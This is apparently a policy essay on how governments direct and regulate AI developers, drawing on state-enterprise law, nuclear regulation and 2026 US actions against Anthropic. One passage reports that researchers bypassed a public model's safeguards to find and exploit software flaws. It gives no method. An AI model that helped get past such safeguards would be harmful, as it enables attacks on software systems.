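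Courts are another check. According to the notes to the Great British Energy Act, public law obliges the government to act rationally and proportionately when it uses its influence over the company. A minister who ordered a release without reading the safety evidence might lose a legal challenge on that ground. Ministers can also face legal challenges over whether to step in at all, as they did in a Supreme Court of New Zealand (2016) case about a state enterprise. Either kind of case could take months, so a challenge would help mainly if the court suspended the order at the start.

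### Who pays

Governments often want state-owned companies to do things that lose money. Suppose ministers want a developer to give hospitals a medical model that costs $50 million a year to run. If the developer has to absorb the cost, it may cut spending elsewhere, perhaps on safety testing, and the cost won't appear in the government's budget. New Zealand requires an agreement under which the government pays for such a service. The spending then appears in the government's accounts, where parliament can ask whether it is worthwhile.

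The payment rule is weak because the government may pay only part of the price and the act sets no minimum. It also may not cover a safety pause, because suspending a model isn't a service to anyone. If ministers kept a model off the market by narrowing the company's permitted activities, they would owe the company nothing under this clause. The company would lose the sales, and its managers would have a financial reason to argue that the model was safe.

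Compensation for a pause would remove some of that resistance, but it could also tempt managers to exaggerate a danger so that the government would pay for a product that was failing anyway. Paying a fixed amount for staff and computing costs, but nothing for lost profits, might be a sensible compromise.

### When obedience counts as the company's interest

Canada deals with the conflict between a director's duty to the corporation and a minister's wishes by treating compliance with a directive as being in the corporation's best interests. Directors must carry out the directive promptly and efficiently. If they do so honestly and with the care of a reasonably prudent person, they aren't accountable for the consequences. The government must also cover their reasonable legal costs if they acted in good faith and, in a case that could lead to a fine, had reasonable grounds to think their conduct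 lawful.

This would make a costly safety pause much easier to order, because a board that delayed a model for six weeks on the cabinet's instructions would have no reason to fear a claim that it had wasted the corporation's money. The board would be equally protected if it released a dangerous model on instructions. The clause moves responsibility to the cabinet in both cases, so its value for safety depends on whether anyone can hold the cabinet to account afterwards.

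Great British Energy's directors have no such clause. According to the legal background to the Great British Energy Act, ordinary company law applies to the company except where the act adds to or modifies it. Since the company must comply with a direction, its directors could argue that obeying one can't breach their duties. They would probably be right, but the Canadian wording would give a director who faced a claim after a disaster more certain protection.

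### Orders that never appear on paper

The British nationalised industries show that formal limits on a minister's power can have little effect. Parliament had left coal prices to the Coal Board, but the board cleared price rises with the minister under a gentlemen's agreement that had no basis in the 1946 act. This gave the minister a say in one of the board's most important decisions without giving a direction, consulting formally or having anything printed in the annual report.

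In 1968 the House of Commons committee on the nationalised industries found that ministers had done roughly the opposite of what Parliament intended, giving the industries little guidance on policy but involving themselves closely in management. Ten years later the government proposed a power to give specific directions, partly so that ministers would intervene in the open. It saw the ban on such directions as part of the problem, because ministers who couldn't give them formally had asked in private instead.

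Board members had good reason to listen to the coal minister, who appointed them, set their pay with the Treasury's approval, and made the rules on how long they served and when they had to leave. In 1970 the minister responsible for the Post Office dismissed its chairman, Lord Hall. This would have made any threat of dismissal believable, though it doesn't prove that ministers used such threats to get particular decisions. Canada's ministers are in a similar position today because they appoint most directors of state-owned corporations to serve "during pleasure", which means the government can remove them without proving misconduct.

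The clearest recent example comes from Australia, where Christine Holgate lost her position as chief executive of Australia Post in October 2020. *The ABC of GBEs*, by the law professor Pamela Hanrahan, describes how Holgate told senators one morning that month about Cartier watches given to four executives as rewards. At 2.40pm the same day, the prime minister told parliament that she "has been instructed to stand aside". The board did not meet until later that afternoon. At 5.25pm the ministers who act as shareholders announced that she would stand aside during an investigation. The chairman said that she agreed to this by telephone at 5.50pm, which she disputes.

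Australia Post's own statute allows the communications minister to give it written directions in the public interest, after consulting the board, and requires that parliament see them. The government can't direct the company in any other way unless a law allows it. The minister had asked the chairman to stand Holgate aside, but the chairman said he hadn't taken this as a formal direction. A Senate committee's majority concluded that the board acted because its shareholder had told or asked it to, not because of concern about her performance. Government members of the committee called the inquiry highly politicised, but nobody disputes that the minister made the request.

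Hanrahan notes that nobody suggested the minister could have formally ordered this, so an informal request achieved something the statute may not have allowed. A chief executive who refused to release an unsafe model could lose her job the same way, in less than three hours. The written record might show only that the board chose a new leader, who then judged the safeguards adequate.

A power that ministers never use is difficult to interpret. By 2025 no energy secretary had given a direction to Great British Nuclear. In Australia, the Department of Finance's *The role of directors in Commonwealth GBE's Guidelines* states that there are no government policy orders. Ministers may respect the boards' independence, or they may get what they want without orders. The Australian government's other guidance makes the second explanation plausible. The Department of Finance's *Government Business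 Enterprises (GBEs) (RMG 126)* states that the government is expected to act when it prefers a different strategic direction from the one a company has proposed.

Canada's protection for directors partly addresses informal pressure from ministers. It covers boards that carry out a formal directive, but not those that comply with an informal request, so a director worried about a lawsuit has a reason to ask the minister to put the order in writing. An AI statute could go further by requiring the board to record and publish any official's request about a particular model. Some informal requests would still go undetected, but a chairman who hid one would be breaking the law.

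### Party committees in Chinese companies

China's Company Law, revised in 2023, gives the Communist Party a formal place in companies that the state owns or controls. Party organisations there are to play a leading role, study and discuss major business matters, and support the company's governing bodies in using their powers. Party rules also require the Party committee to discuss such matters before the board or managers decide them. The same person usually serves as Party secretary and chair of the board.

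These provisions apply to China Telecom, a state-controlled telephone company that also develops the TeleChat models. If its managers considered a release a major matter, the Party committee would discuss it first. The chair, who leads both the committee and the board, would then take the committee's view to the board, so a formal order would hardly be necessary. The board would still adopt the decision in its own name, so outsiders might never learn that the committee had insisted on it.

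The Company Law doesn't include the kinds of limit found in the five statutes. It doesn't confine the committee to general policy, require it to publish its advice or compensate the company for following it. But a committee inside the company can see the test results and object long before a minister would hear about the model. Whether it would depends on what the Party rewards. A committee whose members advance by meeting targets for growth or technology may be no more careful than the managers, many of whom belong to it.

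The law also provides for Party organisations in private companies, but mainly requires those companies to provide the conditions for their activities. The Party's leading role applies only in companies the state controls, so the city funds' minority stakes in Zhipu wouldn't by themselves bring it under that rule. Party officials may well have influence there, but it would not come from this clause.

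### State AI bodies in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

Abu Dhabi's ruler created the Advanced Technology Research Council, the parent of the Technology Innovation Institute, by law in 2020. The council's job is to set research priorities and oversee public research. Saudi Arabia created its Data and AI Authority by royal order in 2019 and placed it directly under the prime minister. Staff at the authority developed ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that HUMAIN has since taken over.

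Neither founding text contains any publicly known rule that limits officials to general instructions, requires them to consult the scientists, or requires them to publish an order about a model. Internal regulations could contain such rules, but these would offer less protection than the same words in Canada or New Zealand. Abu Dhabi's ruler issues the emirate's laws and can change those governing the council. In Saudi Arabia, the crown prince chairs both the authority and HUMAIN, so a duty to consult the chair before giving an order would not require him to consult anyone else.

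The one safety advantage of the short chain of command is speed. A ruler who became worried about a model could probably have it switched off within hours, without having to persuade a cabinet or fear a legal challenge. But a researcher who thought the ruler was wrong would have no formal way to make him explain his decision, and the public would have no reliable way to learn of the disagreement.

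### A minister orders the release of an unsafe model

Suppose a wholly state-owned developer finishes a model in February. Tests suggest it could help an amateur attack a city's water supply, and the board votes unanimously to hold it back for six months. The minister wants it on sale by 1 March, because a foreign rival has just launched a similar model.

In Canada, the minister would first have to consult the board on the content and effect of the proposed directive. The board could share its test results and explain what might happen if the model were released. The minister would then need to convince the cabinet, which is harder than sending a letter because the minister for water might object. But if the cabinet decided that a release was in the public interest, the board would have to carry it out promptly, even if the directors unanimously believed the model was unsafe.

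The directors would still have some discretion in how they carried out the directive. Their duty to act with reasonable care could justify releasing the model to a few customers first, blocking questions about water systems and watching closely for misuse. A directive to "release the model by 1 March" would probably allow all of this. If the directive required release "to the general public, without restrictions", the directors would have to choose between obeying and resigning, and the minister would appoint successors to any who resigned.

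The position would be less certain if another law banned the release of models this dangerous. The board would argue that a directive can't authorise a crime. The government could point out that this part of the Financial Administration Act prevails over conflicting acts unless a law expressly provides otherwise. The board seems to have the better argument, because the act gives priority to its own provisions, not to everything the cabinet orders under them. Parliament could settle the point by stating in the safety law that no directive overrides it.

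New Zealand's ministers couldn't give the same order, because the release is an operating decision, which belongs to the board. They could, however, send a written notice requiring the board to add a performance target to the statement of corporate intent, such as having an advanced model on sale by 1 March. The board would then have to make its decisions in accordance with the statement. It could argue that a target is only a measure of performance, and that missing one for good reasons isn't disobedience. The ministers would reply that a target the board can ignore is pointless. The more closely the target described one particular model, the more it would look like an operating decision.

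Ministers might also try to use the payment clause by asking the developer to provide the model to the public as a service. Under the act, the government and the company "shall enter into an agreement" when the government wants such a service. This more naturally means that ministers can't have the service without an agreement and a price, although it could mean that the board has to accept. The second reading would let ministers order almost anything, which would make the limits on their notices useless.

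If the board still refused, the ministers, who hold every vote, could replace the directors. That would take longer than a Canadian directive and attract more attention. The new directors would also be personally responsible for the release, so some candidates would presumably turn the job down. New Zealand gives directors immunity for supplying information to ministers, but not for following ministers' wishes on a product.

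New Zealand's law therefore protects a cautious board better than Canada's does, but it is less useful to a cautious minister. Suppose the board wanted to release the model and the minister wanted to stop it. In Canada, the cabinet could order a halt as soon as it had consulted the board. In New Zealand, ministers could add a standing rule to the statement of corporate intent, for example that the company's activities don't include selling models above a certain level of danger. This would work well if they had done it a year earlier, but if they first heard of the model on the Wednesday before a Friday release, they would have two days to draft a rule, consult the board and serve the notice.

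A legislature could let the minister give a state-owned developer specific orders to stop, but not specific orders to release a model. There is a precedent for ruling out certain orders in Canada, where the cabinet can direct the Standards Council, which promotes voluntary technical standards, but not on how it promotes them or on giving financial help to a particular person. A similar clause for a state-owned developer could forbid any directive to release a model, restart it or remove its safeguards while the board considers it unsafe. The minister could still replace the board, so the law would also need to give directors fixed terms and allow their dismissal only on a short list of grounds.

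## Keeping owner, operator and regulator apart

A minister's order to a state-owned developer to release an unsafe model has little effect if the release also needs approval from a separate regulator that the minister can't give orders to. Nuclear power has worked on this principle for decades. States own many of the companies that run reactors and also license and inspect those reactors, so lawmakers have had to stop the owner from judging the safety of its own plant.

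### Who answers for a reactor

The main treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, which covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Article 8, as it appears in Euratom's *Convention on nuclear safety*, requires each country to have a regulator with enough authority, expertise, staff and money. The country must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 9 gives prime responsibility for safety to the licence holder, normally the operator, which can't pass that responsibility to its owner or regulator.

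The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) assigns prime responsibility for safety to the operator for as long as the plant exists. The operator can't delegate this responsibility, and still has it if it runs the plant without a licence. The regulator must be free from undue pressure from anyone with an interest in the outcome. If the operator is a branch of government, it must be clearly distinct from, and effectively independent of, the branches that regulate it. States may therefore own reactors, provided that the owner doesn't also decide whether they are safe enough to run.

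These rules reinforce each other. An operator that could hand responsibility to the regulator would have little reason to look for dangers the inspectors had missed, and one that could hand it to the owner could follow an unsafe order and blame the minister. Canada's protection for directors who carry out a cabinet directive is hard to reconcile with the principle that the operator remains responsible, because it excuses them from the consequences.

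The principles bind the IAEA's own operations and those it assists, and states can choose whether to adopt them for other operations. Neither the principles nor the two treaty articles specify how a government may appoint or dismiss the head of the regulator, an omission that mattered in Canada.

### What a British minister may tell the regulator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's civil nuclear sites. Section 92 of the Energy Act 2013 lets the secretary of state direct the ONR on its functions generally or on a specific function, and give it other directions for reasons of national security. None of these directions may concern "the exercise of a regulatory function in a particular case". A minister could order a review of licence conditions across the industry, but could not order the ONR to approve a particular reactor. According to the *Energy Act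 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), ministers should not be able to overrule the regulator's expertise in individual cases.

The one exception is that, in exceptional circumstances relating to national security, the minister may give a direction about a particular case, but only for the purposes of nuclear security. An example in the notes is specific information that the government has received about a threat to a site. The minister must put every direction before Parliament, unless it is one of these exceptional directions and publishing it would harm national security. In that case, he must tell Parliament that he gave the direction and on what date.

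An AI law that copied the exception would need narrower wording. Protecting a reactor from sabotage is a fairly distinct task, whereas almost any decision about a model with strong hacking abilities affects national security. A minister could use a broad exception to make the regulator approve a model that the intelligence services wanted. This would be much harder if the exception covered only protecting model weights from theft.

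A weakness of the British rule is that a minister who can't overrule a refusal might try to abolish the regulator's power to refuse. A general direction can modify the regulator's functions, and the act's wording implies that it can also remove them. The minister would have to do this openly and for every operator, and a court might see it as a disguised decision about a particular case. Ministers also report to Parliament on their use of these powers, as in the UK Government's *Annual Report to Parliament on the exercise of powers under Part 3* (2021).

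Ministers could order the state-owned Great British Nuclear to pursue a particular project, but they couldn't order the ONR to find the design safe.

### How France regulates a company it owns

The French state has owned all of EDF, which runs the country's nuclear power stations, since 2023. A shareholding agency under the economy ministry manages the state's stake. The Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection, an independent public body with five commissioners, regulates safety. The president of the republic appoints three commissioners, including the chair, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint one each. Commissioners may not take instructions from the government. They serve a single six-year term, so a minister can't offer them a second one in return for a favourable decision.

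The government still signs the decree that authorises a new plant, after receiving the authority's opinion, and ministers must approve some of the authority's general rules. But the authority can suspend a reactor without the government's approval if the danger is grave and imminent.

In September 2017 the authority's predecessor ordered EDF to shut all four reactors at Tricastin, in southern France, because an earthquake might breach a canal embankment and flood the site. EDF thought the shutdown was unjustified but complied, and strengthened the embankment before restarting the reactors. The state owned more than 80% of EDF at the time, so it bore most of the cost of its regulator's order.

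The owner can still reorganise the regulator. In 2025 France merged the safety authority with the public institute whose experts had advised it. The government, which owned EDF and wanted more reactors, proposed the merger, and parliament approved it. The government expected the change to make decisions faster and more coherent. Critics, including many of the institute's staff, feared that the public would find it harder to see when experts and decision-makers disagreed.

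### A reactor without its backup power

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a corporation owned by the federal government, ran a 50-year-old reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The reactor made medical isotopes, radioactive substances that doctors use to diagnose and treat illnesses such as cancer. The regulator was the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), led by its president, Linda Keen.

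AECL had until December 2005 to complete seven safety upgrades. One was an emergency power supply to keep cooling water moving through the reactor if an earthquake cut off normal power. AECL never connected it to two of the main pumps. Talisman International, a consultancy, later investigated for AECL and the regulator, the CNSC. Its review, in the CNSC's *Atomic Energy of Canada Limited National Research Universal Reactor Safety System Upgrades*, found that some AECL documents described the upgrades as fully operational. But AECL had told the CNSC in 2006 that the two pump motors were still unconnected, and CNSC staff neither challenged this nor raised it with their managers as a possible breach.

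CNSC records show that the reactor shut down automatically on 16 November 2007 and that AECL restarted it the same day, although people at AECL knew about the missing connection. Two days later AECL shut it down for routine maintenance. The regulator's staff then objected to a restart, and the shutdown became open-ended.

The Federal Court of Canada's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009) describes what followed. On 27 November AECL proposed to restart with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would require a licence change, and therefore a hearing and an adequate safety case, the documented argument that the reactor could run safely. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December. On Saturday 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, phoned Keen and asked for an immediate hearing. She told him she was still waiting for AECL's application.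 The next day AECL said it could supply the information by 13 December.

The government acted sooner. On 10 December the cabinet drew up a directive to the commission. The law allowed only directives "of general application on broad policy matters", so the cabinet couldn't order a restart. Instead, it told the commission to take into account the health of Canadians who depended on isotopes from reactors. Keen received the directive at 11am on 11 December. That afternoon, before the commission could do much in response, the government introduced a bill to restart the reactor.

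The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to permit the resumption and continuation of the operation* (2007) became law on 12 December. It let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions about the pumps, but only if AECL itself was satisfied that this was safe. The regulator kept all its other powers over the site. Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory bypass* notes that every party in the House of Commons, where the government had no majority, supported the bill.

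Lunn wrote to Keen on 27 December that he was considering recommending her removal as president. She denied misconduct and asked for an independent inquiry. Late on 15 January 2008, hours before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee, she learned that the cabinet had dismissed her as president. She remained a member of the commission until she resigned in September.

### Safer than before, or safe enough?

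Lunn defended the government the next morning, as the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources' *Evidence* (2008) records. He said the reactor supplied more than half of the world's medical isotopes, which doctors used in 25,000 procedures a day. Medical experts had told the government that people would die if the shortage continued. Two nuclear experts had advised that the reactor would be safer than ever with one pump connected, and an official of the regulator had said it would be no less safe than before. Lunn argued that Keen should have used her powers to bring the matter to a hearing quickly, and denied interfering in the commission's decision. He also noted that AECL disputed whether the pump connections were part of its licence.

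Keen gave her answer to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources two weeks later. She said that the accepted international limit for the chance of a nuclear fuel failure was one in a million, and that with neither pump connected the chance at Chalk River was one in a thousand. Until the directive arrived, the commission had no legal authority to weigh isotope supplies against safety. It had still offered to meet within 24 hours of receiving a complete application, instead of the usual 60 days, but AECL had not sent one. The commission had also relaxed hospital licences so that doctors could use other isotopes.

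Both accounts can be largely true, because the government compared the reactor with its own past and Keen compared it with an international standard. Her figure was also for a reactor with neither pump connected, whereas AECL was proposing to connect one. If her figures were annual, as such figures usually are, the risk over 120 days with neither pump connected would have been about one in 3,000. Connecting one pump would presumably have lowered it. A reasonable person could accept that risk to prevent deaths from delayed treatment, but it isn't obvious that the operator should make that decision. Keen objected that the act in effect let a state-owned corporation regulate itself.

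The choice may also have been less stark than it looked. If AECL had filed by 13 December and the commission had met within a day, it could have decided on 14 December, two days after the bill became law. The government couldn't count on this, since AECL had repeatedly changed its plans and Keen had called AECL's safety case deficient. The commission might also have refused approval.

### What failed and what Parliament overrode

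AECL failed first. It had prime responsibility for the reactor and ran it for almost two years without a safeguard it had undertaken to install. The regulator's inspection failed next, even though its staff had the information in writing. Talisman traced the long shutdown to a culture of informality in both organisations, which relied on individual experts instead of set procedures. The review recommended clarifying the licence requirements (Dalton, 2008, *‘Lessons Learned’ Report Into NRU Shutdown Outlines 15 Recommendations*). A clearer licence might have prevented the dispute over whether AECL had broken it.

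Parliament then lawfully overrode the requirement for the regulator's consent. Keen accepted this, telling the committee that Parliament was supreme. A rule that ministers can't decide particular cases doesn't stop a legislature from doing so. But the rule did force the government to legislate, which, unlike a telephone call to the regulator, meant acting in public, winning votes from other parties, and naming the two licence conditions it wanted to suspend. The permission would also lapse after 120 days unless Parliament renewed it.

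Keen's job security was the protection that failed most clearly. The law let members of the commission serve "during good behaviour", so the cabinet needed cause to remove them, but it did not extend this protection to the presidency. The Federal Court of Canada held in April 2009 that Keen had held that post "at pleasure", so the cabinet needed only to give her notice and consider her reply. The judge added that the government's treatment of her would have been unfair if the stronger protection had applied to the presidency. He also found that the parts of the Convention on Nuclear Safety cited to him did not protect a regulator's president from dismissal.

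Keen's dismissal couldn't affect the restart, which Parliament had already authorised, but her successors would have known that they might be dismissed if they refused the government. Canada's auditor general, Sheila Fraser, told the committee that the affair raised questions about regulators' independence. Keen said that the commission had lost its legal services on the morning of 10 December, while the cabinet was preparing its directive. A regulator needs lawyers whom the government can't withdraw during a dispute with ministers.

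The owner had also contributed to the emergency. In committee testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness said that AECL had meant to retire the reactor by 2005, but defects had kept its two replacements from making isotopes. Fraser reported that by 2002 the government had gone seven years without approving AECL's corporate plan, and that the 2007–08 plan was still unapproved. She didn't connect these problems to the shutdown. But with a working replacement, the regulator could have kept the old reactor closed without endangering patients.

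The Government of Canada's *Directive to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Regarding the Health of Canadians* (2007) was still among the country's regulations in November 2025. It might help a future commission approve a restart in a similar shortage, but it doesn't require the commission to do so.

### Laboratories that a contractor runs

In 2015 Canada turned the operation of Chalk River over to a private consortium, while AECL kept ownership of the site. This *government-owned, contractor-operated* model came from the United States, where the Department of Energy owns laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore but hires contractors to run them.

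The department owns the land, the buildings, most of the equipment and the nuclear materials. It sets the laboratory's missions and budget and writes its safety orders into the contract. The contractor, often a company formed by universities and engineering firms, employs the staff and decides how to carry out the work. For the more hazardous nuclear facilities, the contractor must analyse possible accidents and propose safeguards, and the department must approve the analysis. The contractor can then work within the approved limits without asking each time, but needs new approval for a change that could create a danger the analysis didn't cover.

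An AI developer could work the same way. The government might own the computers and the weights, while a contractor employed the researchers and ran experiments within approved limits on scale, internet access and dangerous capabilities. This would avoid the delays that kept training out of the draft golden share. But approval would mean less than it does at a plutonium laboratory, because researchers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

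Several people can stop work at a laboratory. Federal rules let a worker do so on discovering an imminent danger or other serious hazard. The contractor's managers can halt a whole facility. In 2013, for example, the director of Los Alamos paused work at its main plutonium plant because of weak controls against accidental nuclear chain reactions. The department's contracting officer, who manages the contract, can order a stop if the contractor's conduct causes substantial harm or imminent danger. The officer then decides whether work may resume, and the contractor can't claim extra fees for the lost time.

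Taxpayers pay most of the cost of a serious accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Department of Energy covers a contractor's liability to the public for a nuclear accident up to a limit of more than $10 billion, even if the contractor was grossly negligent. The contractor can be fined, and it can lose its annual fee and the renewal of its contract. In 2014 a drum of waste, wrongly packed at Los Alamos, burst in an underground store in New Mexico, and the store took in no waste for almost three years. The department cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for that year by about 90%, or more than $57 million. The penalty was severe for the contractor but equal to only a small part of the government's cost.

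Without the indemnity, few universities or companies would accept the work, and the contractor might be unable to pay victims. But the indemnity also leaves the contractor with less to lose from a disaster than the public has, so safety depends heavily on the department's supervision. The department isn't a neutral supervisor, because it owns and funds the laboratories and wants the weapons research they produce. It also sets most of their nuclear safety rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, has no authority over most of this work.

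In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check. Its five members can investigate the department's defence nuclear sites, hold hearings and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject each one. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who then decides. But the board can't fine contractors or halt work. Its influence comes from expertise, publicity and access to information. In 2018 the department issued an order that the board believed would restrict that access, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to information.

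### Licensing a model like a reactor

Much of this law would work for AI with few changes. A statute could make the developer responsible for safety regardless of who owns it, bar ministers from directing the regulator's decisions on particular models, and protect the regulator's head from dismissal without cause. The regulator would also need its own lawyers and a budget not controlled by the ministry that manages the state's shares.

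The Canadian override would be much riskier for AI decisions that can't be reversed. If a regulator suspended a state-owned developer's medical model because a required monitoring system wasn't working, a 120-day act could restore the service to the hospitals that relied on it, and the developer could still switch it off later. But if the act allowed the developer to publish the model's weights, they couldn't be recalled when the 120 days ended. The isotope shortage also shows why hospitals need a second supplier, because without one a regulator may have the legal power to stop a service but be unable to use it without seriously harming patients.

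An AI regulator would find it harder to make Keen's main argument. She could point to an international limit of one in a million, and even the people who overrode her knew which standard the reactor had missed. Regulators have no agreed limit for AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and G42 set their own thresholds, and nobody can reliably calculate the yearly chance that a given model will help cause a catastrophe. A minister who wanted a model released could therefore call the regulator's refusal one opinion among several.

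A licence could instead require safeguards that an inspector can check, such as a working shutdown system, encrypted weights and approval by two people before anyone exports the weights. These conditions resemble the requirement at Chalk River, where the question was whether AECL had connected the two pumps. A regulator could defend them against a minister more easily than a general finding that a model is too dangerous. However, a model could meet every condition and still be dangerous in a way the drafters hadn't foreseen. The IAEA faces a milder form of this problem with its own limits, which it treats as the legal maximum, not as proof that an operator has done enough.

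Regulators would also struggle to find the facts. The CNSC's staff missed the importance of an unconnected pump that AECL had described to them in a letter. An AI regulator would have to find abilities that the developer may not know about, which takes specialists, computing capacity and access to the model without its usual safeguards. Few regulators can do this without help. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release, but it depends on developers' cooperation and can't refuse a licence. A regulator that borrowed its testers from a state-owned developer would weaken the separation that nuclear rules require, because the operator's staff would be producing the evidence against their employer.

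A body like the American safety board could start work sooner, because it needs neither an agreed risk limit nor the power to license. It could examine a state-owned developer's test results, publish its advice, and require the responsible minister to explain any decision to reject that advice. It would need a legal right to see the results from the start, since the minister who owned the developer would have the most to gain from withholding them.

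## Orders to developers the government does not own

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. By the end of the night, no customer could use either model. The government had no known shares in Anthropic, no seat on its board and no veto in its charter. Four months earlier, it had fought the company over military contracts, but in that dispute it wanted fewer restrictions on a model. Both episodes help to show what a government could gain by buying shares.

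### How Mythos and Fable went offline

The Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models share an underlying system. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable has stronger safeguards and was available to the public. Days after its release, researchers at Amazon bypassed those safeguards and used Fable to look for flaws and write code that exploited them, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

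The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked all of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that cited national security authorities without giving details of the concern. The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sensitive exports. The act exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim but would struggle to win by arguing that officials had misjudged the evidence.

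Anthropic complied with the order but thought the evidence was weak. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without one. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. The bypass was real, and Anthropic later blocked it in most cases, but it is still in dispute whether the bypass gave users any ability they couldn't get elsewhere.

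The department lifted the ban in stages. It first let Anthropic supply Mythos to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it dropped the licence requirement for both models. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also added a filter against the bypass, accepting that it would block more harmless requests, and offered the government more early access to its models.

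The government could only forbid access, but Anthropic did new safety work because it wanted its products back on sale. A veto over releases would have given the government similar bargaining power.

Export controls were still a poor way to block an unsafe model. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable, including the bypass. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish who their users are. A developer with such controls could keep a dangerous model available to Americans during the next ban. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

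### Voluntary review and the GPT-5.6 preview

President Trump's executive order on voluntary 30-day reviews, signed ten days before the ban, let officials learn about a model but gave them no power to stop it. Early testing can also miss problems. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the bypass that led to the ban became known only after the launch.

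Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI began with a limited preview. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

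OpenAI was legally free to refuse a request. But the Commerce Department had just taken a rival's best models off the market, and OpenAI could reasonably fear the same treatment. In early July, OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government a 5% stake, which would have added little to that pressure.

### The Pentagon wants fewer limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history of the dispute over military use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon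 asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

The two limits were contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, enforce the terms by technical means, or switch the model off. But it trains its models to refuse some tasks, which later became important in court.

The Pentagon held that the law and the country's leaders, not a supplier, determine how the armed forces fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation.

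Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said it had no objection to the operation in question, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon had a fair point about the telephone call, since a commander in combat can't wait for a company's permission. But the offer of exceptions made the restrictions looser than an absolute ban. The Pentagon also had the obvious alternative of buying from a company with fewer conditions.

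On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the same time.

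### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also held that one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She found that the statute also didn't allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

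There was little evidence that the Pentagon genuinely feared a security risk. It had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and its records contained no supply chain concern about the company before the dispute escalated. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

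The government won the other case in September, by two votes to one. The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the appeals court applied this to Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the word "sabotage" beside it. Otherwise, she thought, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

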